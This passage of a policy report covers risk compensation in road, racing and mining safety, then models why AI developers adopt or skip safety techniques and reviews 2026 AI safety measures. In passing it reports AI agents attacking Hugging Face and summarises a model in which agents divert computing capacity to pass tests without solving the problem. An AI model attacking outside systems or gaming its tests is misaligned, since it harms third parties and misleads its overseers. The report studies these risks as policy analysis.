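A Munich taxi company fitted ABS to part of its fleet and left otherwise identical cars without it. Over three years the taxis had 747 accidents. Cars with ABS had slightly more than their share, but the difference could have been due to chance. To see how the drivers behaved, observers posed as passengers on 113 trips along a set route. Drivers with ABS took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more near-collisions. Some of the cars also carried instruments, which recorded extremely hard braking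 more often in the cars with ABS.

The company later made drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with bad records. Accidents then fell. Gerald Wilde, a Canadian psychologist, used the study to support his theory that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they reach it. On that theory a safety device changes how people drive without changing how often they get hurt, while a financial penalty lowers the target.

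The study is good evidence that the drivers changed how they drove, but weaker evidence that this cancelled the whole benefit of ABS. Even if the 747 accidents had split evenly between two groups of equal size, chance could have moved the ratio between them by about 15 percent in either direction, so an ABS benefit of 5 or 10 percent could easily have gone unnoticed. Taxi drivers also have more reason to hurry than most motorists.

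Later studies of whole national fleets found a benefit of about that size. In a 2009 evaluation for the US road safety agency, Charles Kahane and Jennifer Dang found that ABS cut the rate of crashes by 6 percent in cars and 8 percent in light trucks and vans. Its net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero. Cars with ABS hit fewer pedestrians and had fewer collisions on wet roads, but they ran off the road more often. Some of those drivers may have been going too fast because they trusted the brakes. Others may have taken no extra risk but swerved in a panic, and steered off the road because their wheels still gripped.

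### Car safety rules and stock-car racing

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, made the best-known claim of full offset. From the mid-1960s, American law required new cars to have seat belts, collapsible steering columns, padded dashboards and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without them.

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman estimated how road deaths had depended on factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers before the safety rules, then used the result to predict deaths in the years after them. The actual death rate was no lower than predicted. The figures over time suggested that fewer people had died inside cars, but that there had been more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents. Peltzman attributed this to protected drivers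 driving less carefully. In this report's terms, the safety devices were a cost reduction, because a driver in a hurry now gave up less safety for each minute saved.

Critics attacked both Peltzman's data and his method. Leon Robertson, a public health researcher, compared cars built to the federal standards with older ones and estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths from 1975 to 1978, with no sign of extra pedestrian deaths. John Graham and Steven Garber showed in 1984 that Peltzman's result depended heavily on the form of his equation. Linear and logarithmic forms fitted the earlier years about equally well, but they can give very different predictions for years well beyond the data.

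Alma Cohen and Liran Einav avoided part of the problem in 2003 by comparing American states that passed seat belt laws at different times. They found that belt use reduced deaths, though by much less than the government had assumed, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers became more careless. So in ordinary driving, it looks unlikely that carelessness cancels out the whole benefit of seat belts. A smaller effect could have gone undetected, because total road deaths are a crude measure of how people drive.

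Racing is easier to study, because officials record every crash and the drivers and cars are known. In a 2007 study of NASCAR races, Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit related the number of accidents to how well the cars protected their drivers. They found strong support for the idea that drivers race more recklessly in safer cars.

The racing star Dale Earnhardt died in a crash in February 2001, and later that year NASCAR required a restraint that stops the driver's head from snapping forward. In 2010, Adam Pope and Robert Tollison found that accidents increased once drivers wore it. But no driver died in NASCAR's top series in the twenty years after the requirement. NASCAR also introduced softer track walls and safer cars in that period, so the restraint doesn't account for all of the improvement. Drivers appear to have raced harder because they were better protected, which offset part of the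 safety gain but left most of it intact.

### When people gave the gain back

How much of a safety improvement people kept depended mostly on what they could gain by taking more risk. A brakeman with an automatic coupler had nothing to gain by coupling more dangerously, but a colliery owner with a good seam shut off by gas had a lot to gain, as did a racing driver a few metres behind the leader. This fits Trammell's explanation that risk compensation is strongest far from the capability limit.

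Who bore the loss also mattered. Miners died working the gassy seam while the colliery owner sold the coal from it. The Munich drivers became more careful when they had to pay for the damage themselves.

The kind of advance is a poorer guide to whether total deaths fell. The lamp and the flight instruments both made greater safety possible, but total deaths rose for decades after each. Air brakes improved train performance, but their effect on total deaths can't be separated from that of the business cycle. The coupler comes closest to a safety gain that people kept, and it is the only one of these devices that gave its user no new way to take risks.

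Most of the offset came from people using the safer thing more, or using it in new places. There is little evidence that they used it so recklessly that each use became as dangerous as before. That evidence comes mainly from one fleet of taxis and from Peltzman's equation, which later studies contradict.

### Accidents that people could learn from

People got more coal and more journeys when safety gains led to greater use, but greater use is more harmful when a single accident could be a catastrophe for everyone. Suppose each of 10 AI systems has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such an accident, so the overall risk is about 1 percent. If research cuts the chance to 1 in 4,000 and developers respond by deploying 100 systems, the overall risk rises to about 2.5 percent, even though each system is four times safer.

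The older technologies also gave constant feedback. Coupling accidents killed 310 trainmen in 1893 alone, enough for the government to see within a few years whether the new equipment was working. The explosion at Felling prompted Davy to invent his lamp, the explosions after 1816 exposed its faults, and investigators could still go down the other mines to find out what had gone wrong. Accident rates in flying fell partly because engineers investigated one crash after another. This feedback depended on accidents that were frequent, happened in one place and left most people alive.

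The kind of AI catastrophe that worries safety researchers might have none of these features. Developers would have no yearly death rate to warn them that they were taking too much risk, and the worst case would leave nobody to correct the mistake. History is also a biased sample, because humanity survived every technology in it. The rise and later fall in total deaths from coal and flying is therefore weak evidence that humanity would survive a similar rise in risk from AI.

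The record is more relevant to everyday AI failures, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files or a chatbot that gives in to a jailbreak. These happen often and do limited damage. Companies can investigate them afterwards, much as railway inspectors did with accidents. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a failure of this kind, though a serious one, and OpenAI tightened its monitoring within weeks.

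## Which kinds markets adopt and which need rules or agreements

OpenAI tightened its monitoring after its agents attacked Hugging Face, although the extra monitoring is expensive and no law required it. Other precautions go unused because no developer has enough reason of its own to pay for them.

### What a developer adopts unprompted

A developer adopts a safety technique of its own accord when the private benefit exceeds the private cost:

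$$V\,\Delta s + R > K$$

As in the single-developer model, *V* is only what the developer itself would lose in a disaster. Δ*s* is the rise in the safety level, *R* is the extra revenue from a better product, and *K* is everything the technique costs, including delay and lost performance.

Suppose a disaster would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $18 billion. A technique that cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point is worth $20 million to the developer and $200 million to society as a whole. The table applies the test to invented techniques that each cut the chance by one percentage point. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

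| Technique | Cost | Extra revenue | Developer's net gain | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance-enhancing safety | 30 | 40 | +30 | +210 |
| Existing safeguard, before a cost reduction | 50 | 0 | −30 | +150 |
| The same safeguard, after it | 15 | 0 | +5 | +185 |
| Effectiveness gain | 120 | 0 | −100 | +80 |

Even a developer that ignores disasters altogether would adopt the first technique, because its revenue exceeds its cost. The cost reduction changes the developer's choice only because it takes the price below $20 million, so a fall from $50 million to $25 million would have changed nothing. The developer rejects the more effective technique because it is expensive, as first versions often are, but would adopt a cheap version.

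In practice, developers have mostly adopted safety techniques that improve performance and not those that reduce it. RLHF spread through the industry without any rule requiring it, and no leading developer has replaced its main training method with Scientist AI, which Dung and Mai expect to be safer but much less capable. But Anthropic ran its first jailbreak classifiers even though they used a lot of compute. A developer may do this because it has more to lose than outsiders think, or because it cares about other people's losses.

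Competition can keep developers from adopting a safety technique even when all of them would gain if everyone adopted it. Suppose a technique brings each developer $20 million in benefits but costs $12 million and delays its product by two months. If every developer accepts the delay, it costs each of them $5 million, leaving a net gain of $3 million. A developer that delays alone loses $60 million as customers go elsewhere, for a net loss of $52 million. One that skips the technique while its rivals wait picks up their customers. No developer will therefore adopt it without a rule or agreement, though each would like all of them to. American railways had a milder version of this problem with air brakes on freight cars, which is partly why it took the law of 1893 to get them fitted.

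### When outsiders apply the pressure

The adoption test assumes that a developer looks for the most safety per dollar. Buck Shlegeris, who wrote Redwood Research's essay on safety and usefulness, describes two situations in which that is roughly right. In the first, the developer shares the safety advocate's beliefs but has to hurry, perhaps because a careless competitor is a year behind. In the second, the developer cares less about the risk but will make concessions up to some total cost. For example, employees who threaten to quit can choose which changes to ask for and check that the company made them, so they will pick the ones that reduce risk the most per dollar.

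In both situations, better safety technology and a larger safety budget each make the system safer. Shlegeris adds that a hurried but reasonable developer will spend more on safety if its own capability research goes well, because extra speed is worth less once it has a lead. He expects this effect to be weak, since advances leak to competitors through products, new hires and hacking.

His argument changes when the company is trying to satisfy regulators, the public or badly informed staff, who may be content with little safety. Suppose a $10 million safeguard cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, but outsiders can't see it working. Another $10 million safeguard cuts the chance by only a tenth of a point, but it makes a good public demonstration and saves the company $15 million in trouble with its critics. With *V* at $2 billion, the first is worth $20 million to the company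 and the second $17 million. If the company thinks a disaster would cost it half as much, the first is worth $10 million and the second $16 million, so it picks the weaker safeguard.

Shlegeris therefore suggests judging a proposal by its political feasibility as well as its cost: how easy it is to explain, who happens to like it, and whether anyone can verify it. If a technique fails the adoption test, research on how outsiders could verify it may help as much as research on making it cheaper.

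### The most reckless rival sets the level

Voluntary restraint is hardest to sustain when one careless developer can cause a disaster for everyone. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models this case. Developers compete, and each chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. A looser technology is more powerful, but looseness beyond some unknown level causes a catastrophe for all of them. If *x* is a developer's looseness, its chance of winning is *x*^*α* divided by the sum of *x*^*α* across all developers. The larger *α* is, the more a small advantage matters. A developer that is 10 percent looser than its only rival wins 57 percent of the time when *α* is 3, and 95 percent when *α* is 30.

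The chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest developer, so a developer that is stricter than a rival can loosen to the rival's level and improve its chance of winning without adding risk. In equilibrium, all developers therefore choose the same level of strictness, even if some care more than others about avoiding catastrophe. A level can last only if the developer keenest to win has no incentive to be looser.

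Let *π* be the value of winning to that developer, when a catastrophe costs it 1. If the risk rises in proportion to looseness, the lowest chance of catastrophe that can last is

$$\left[\,1+\frac{N^2}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1+\pi/N}{\alpha\,\pi}\,\right]^{-1}$$

The table gives values calculated from this formula for *π* = 0.1, where everyone considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good.

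| Developers | Chance of catastrophe, *α* = 3 | Chance of catastrophe, *α* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

In this model, the danger is greatest with two rivals. When there are many, a small advantage is less likely to decide the outcome, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each of them. A single developer would take no risk. In Gan's model, and in Polborn's later model with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, more rivals meant more danger.

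If one of two developers has a *π* of 0.3 and the other still has 0.1, then with *α* at 3 the risk rises from 6.7 to 16 percent. The cautious developer takes as much of that risk as the reckless one. In this model, an agreement that only cautious developers sign has no effect.

Better safety techniques don't help either, at least while developers can still loosen their restrictions. Polborn points out that the equilibrium risk doesn't depend on how fast danger rises with looseness. If research halves the danger at every level of looseness, the developers become twice as loose and the risk stays the same. A binding cap on looseness does reduce the risk, and setting it at half the level the developers would have chosen halves the risk.

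An agreement can help even without enforcement. Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium in this model, because no developer gains by being careful alone. If developers are stuck there, talking may be enough to move them to the safest equilibrium, since no one gains by leaving it. To reduce risk further, say from 6.7 to 3 percent, they need some way to punish cheating.

### Penalties, rewards and pledges

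*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) examines how punishment and reward affect a race between two developers. In each round a developer either follows safety precautions and moves at speed 1, or skips them and moves at a higher speed *s*. The winner takes a large prize, but one that skipped precautions loses everything with probability *p*. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has paid best.

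The outcome depends on *p*:

- Below 1 − 1/*s*, skipping precautions is better for the developers as a group, and they skip them.
- Above 1 − 1/(3*s*), caution is better and developers choose it unprompted.
- Between the two, everyone would be better off cautious, but the reckless strategy spreads.

With *s* = 1.5 the cutoffs are 33 and 78 percent, and only the range between them calls for intervention.

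Han and colleagues don't vary the kind of safety technique, but their cutoffs show how cheaper safety differs from safety that improves performance. Suppose a cost reduction shrinks the advantage of skipping precautions from 1.5 to 1.1. The lower cutoff falls to 9 percent but the upper one falls only to 70 percent, so the range that needs intervention gets wider. Caution is now worthwhile in many more cases, but a reckless developer is still slightly faster, and even the smallest lead wins the whole prize. The upper cutoff never drops below 67 percent, however cheap safety gets. If the technique instead makes the careful developer faster, caution wins at any level of risk.

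This work studies how developers reward and punish each other, with no government involved, although Jensen and colleagues appear to summarise it as a study of government taxes and subsidies. A careful developer slows a reckless rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, or speeds up a careful one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also somewhat slows the developer that takes it.

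In the range that needs intervention, punishment usually works at least as well as reward. It can work even when it slows the punisher as much as the offender. But if the risk is low, strong punishment suppresses fast development that would have been worth the risk, a problem Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards don't have this drawback. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when a technology's risk is unknown, and that strong penalties suit technologies known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft models.

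The warning about over-regulation depends on the assumption that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. Suppose a safe race is worth 1, and a reckless one is worth 1.5 if it goes well and nothing if it ends in disaster. Recklessness is then worthwhile if the risk of disaster is below 33 percent. If a disaster also harms outsiders by 3.5, the threshold falls to 10 percent. The concern about overly strong penalties therefore weakens as the harm to bystanders grows.

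In a follow-up paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), developers can choose whether to make a binding promise to act safely. Only those who break the promise face sanctions. In every short race the model covers, this gives socially good outcomes, whether other developers or an institution imposes the sanctions. These outcomes depend on the sanctions as well as the promise.

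### Prices and disobedient agents

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) describes a narrow form of market discipline that works through wages rather than through customers rewarding careful developers. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. When agents divert more, firms produce less and hire fewer people, so wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable. Because the agents put some value on profit, they divert less than they otherwise would.

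This restraint weakens if diversion also raises the chance of a loss that affects all firms. The loss reduces profits but not the agent's reward for passing its test, so useful work becomes less attractive to the agent and it diverts more. Two outcomes can then be stable, one with little diversion and one with a lot.

The result most relevant to rules is about verification, such as hidden tests that catch an agent cheating. Firms gain from checking their own agents, so they do some of it without being required to. If all firms check more, useful production expands and wages rise. This makes useful AI work less profitable and undoes part of the benefit, so more verification alone may or may not leave people better off. But welfare rises if firms together move a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification. Gan similarly finds that rivals forced to spend more on safety put the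 rest of their compute into speed. In both models, requiring more safety work achieves more when combined with a limit on something else.

Nobody knows how much this matters in practice. Pinter asked four language models for plausible values. In their central answers, diversion was 1 to 7 percent of capacity and the chance of a common loss was 0.1 to 1.3 percent. In two of the bad scenarios they supplied, that chance was about 68 and 83 percent. These figures are language models' opinions about a simplified economy, not measurements.

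### What the measures of 2026 secure

Governments and developers adopted several measures in 2026. The table compares three of them.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Main requirements | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, a board committee | None in law |
| Illinois law, signed in July | Developers of the most advanced models | A published plan for catastrophic risks, reports before releases and after incidents, a yearly outside audit for the largest | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
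| Paris call, November | 10 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and six governments | Some independent testing, early warnings, shutdown when systems go wrong | Unclear |

The White House Accord covers monitoring models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, both in training and in use. Most signatories were already doing some of this, so the accord mainly secures safeguards that companies would adopt, or come close to adopting, without it. It doesn't set a safety level or limit how fast companies develop AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together. An auditor can therefore find that a company's controls work as intended even if they were designed to do little.

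Trump called the accord "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who attended without signing. By the logic of Polborn's model, it matters more that no Chinese developer signed. The accord may still gain some force. *What’s In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that never signed. If courts came to agree, a developer without these controls would have more to lose after an accident, so *V* would be larger.

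California and New York already require large developers to disclose how they manage serious risks, as do parts of the European Union's AI Act, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The Illinois law is the first state law to also require an outside audit of compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

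Audits make it harder for a developer to announce a safeguard and then quietly drop it. They do less for safeguards the developer never promised. Developers write their own plans, and each promise they add is one more an auditor could catch them breaking. The fines are also small. In the earlier example, a developer that had promised the effectiveness gain would save $100 million by not delivering it. A $3 million fine wouldn't change that decision, but a public finding of non-compliance might.

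The written commitments in the Paris call go further, because promising to shut systems down means promising to give up performance. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta haven't signed. In this situation, Polborn's cautious developers end up matching the reckless one.

The three measures make developers do what they already said they would do, and let others check whether they did. None of them ensures that developers adopt an expensive technique that raises the maximum achievable level of safety.

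### Matching the instrument to the kind

Publication and open tools suit techniques that already pass the adoption test. A rival that reads about a cheaper monitor or a training method that customers like will copy it without being asked. When this fails to improve safety, it is usually because developers use the gain to increase capability. A developer may also keep a good technique secret to stay ahead of its rivals. Publishing a more effective but expensive technique changes little until somebody makes it cheaper, so public funding to reduce its cost may be worth more than another paper describing it.

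Buyers and insurers can make a technique worth adopting when it otherwise wouldn't be. Suppose a government will buy only from developers that use the $120 million technique, and the contract is worth $110 million in profit. The developer then gains 20 + 110 − 120, or $10 million, by adopting it. An insurer changes *V* instead. If the developer buys cover for $5 billion of harm to others, a technique that lowers the risk by one percentage point should cut the premium by up to $50 million. That is enough to pay for the $50 million safeguard but not the $120 million one.

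Both depend on the payer recognising the safety they pay for. A buyer mostly cares about harm to itself, and an insurer has no accident record to use in pricing a catastrophe. Cover also stops at the policy limit, so in the example the premium doesn't reflect $13 billion of the harm to others.

Mandated minimums suit techniques that are worth using for society as a whole but not for the developer alone. They also solve the problem of the two-month delay, because all developers have to wait. But a rule that names a technique can keep developers using it after better ones appear. If a law in early 2025 had required separate classifiers for a chatbot's questions and answers, Anthropic would have had to keep its first design, which was weaker and more expensive, and would have had little reason to look for a better one. The Illinois law avoids this by requiring developers to update their own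 plans every year, but it lets them decide what the plans include.

A rule that requires a result leaves developers free to find cheaper ways of reaching it. But somebody has to measure the result, and developers will then optimize for the measure instead. Nobody has a good measure for the largest risks. Polborn recalls that Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of destroying all life on Earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model.

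Shlegeris doubts that a legal limit on the yearly risk of an AI takeover would work, even though in principle it would lead companies to choose the most efficient safeguards. He expects companies to run risks of around 10 or 20 percent a year. A government that believed those figures would do something far more drastic than set a limit, so he expects any assessment that satisfies a regulator to be wrong.

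The remaining option, limits on capability or pace, suits cases where no existing technique is good enough or where rivals would use every safety gain to build more powerful systems. Limits are the only option here that works in Polborn's model without changing what developers want. They are also the bluntest, because they delay useful systems along with dangerous ones. A company can also exceed a limit internally long before outsiders notice. A charge on computing capacity can backfire. In one of Pinter's two-industry examples, it makes people better off when applied to the first industry but worse off when applied to the second, because growth in the second pushes agents in the first towards useful work.

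Limits also have to apply across borders. Jensen and colleagues note that a country has a reason to regulate too little if that helps it outcompete others. One solution they describe, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, is for the leading country to share some of its technology with a lagging one that agrees to leave the race. The leader has a reason to offer this only if the two aren't too close in capability.

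The United States and China are far from such a bargain. In September 2026 they discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other, but it wasn't yet working by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). They were also preparing to discuss how to share methods for testing advanced systems. Meanwhile, warnings depended largely on senior officials contacting each other directly.
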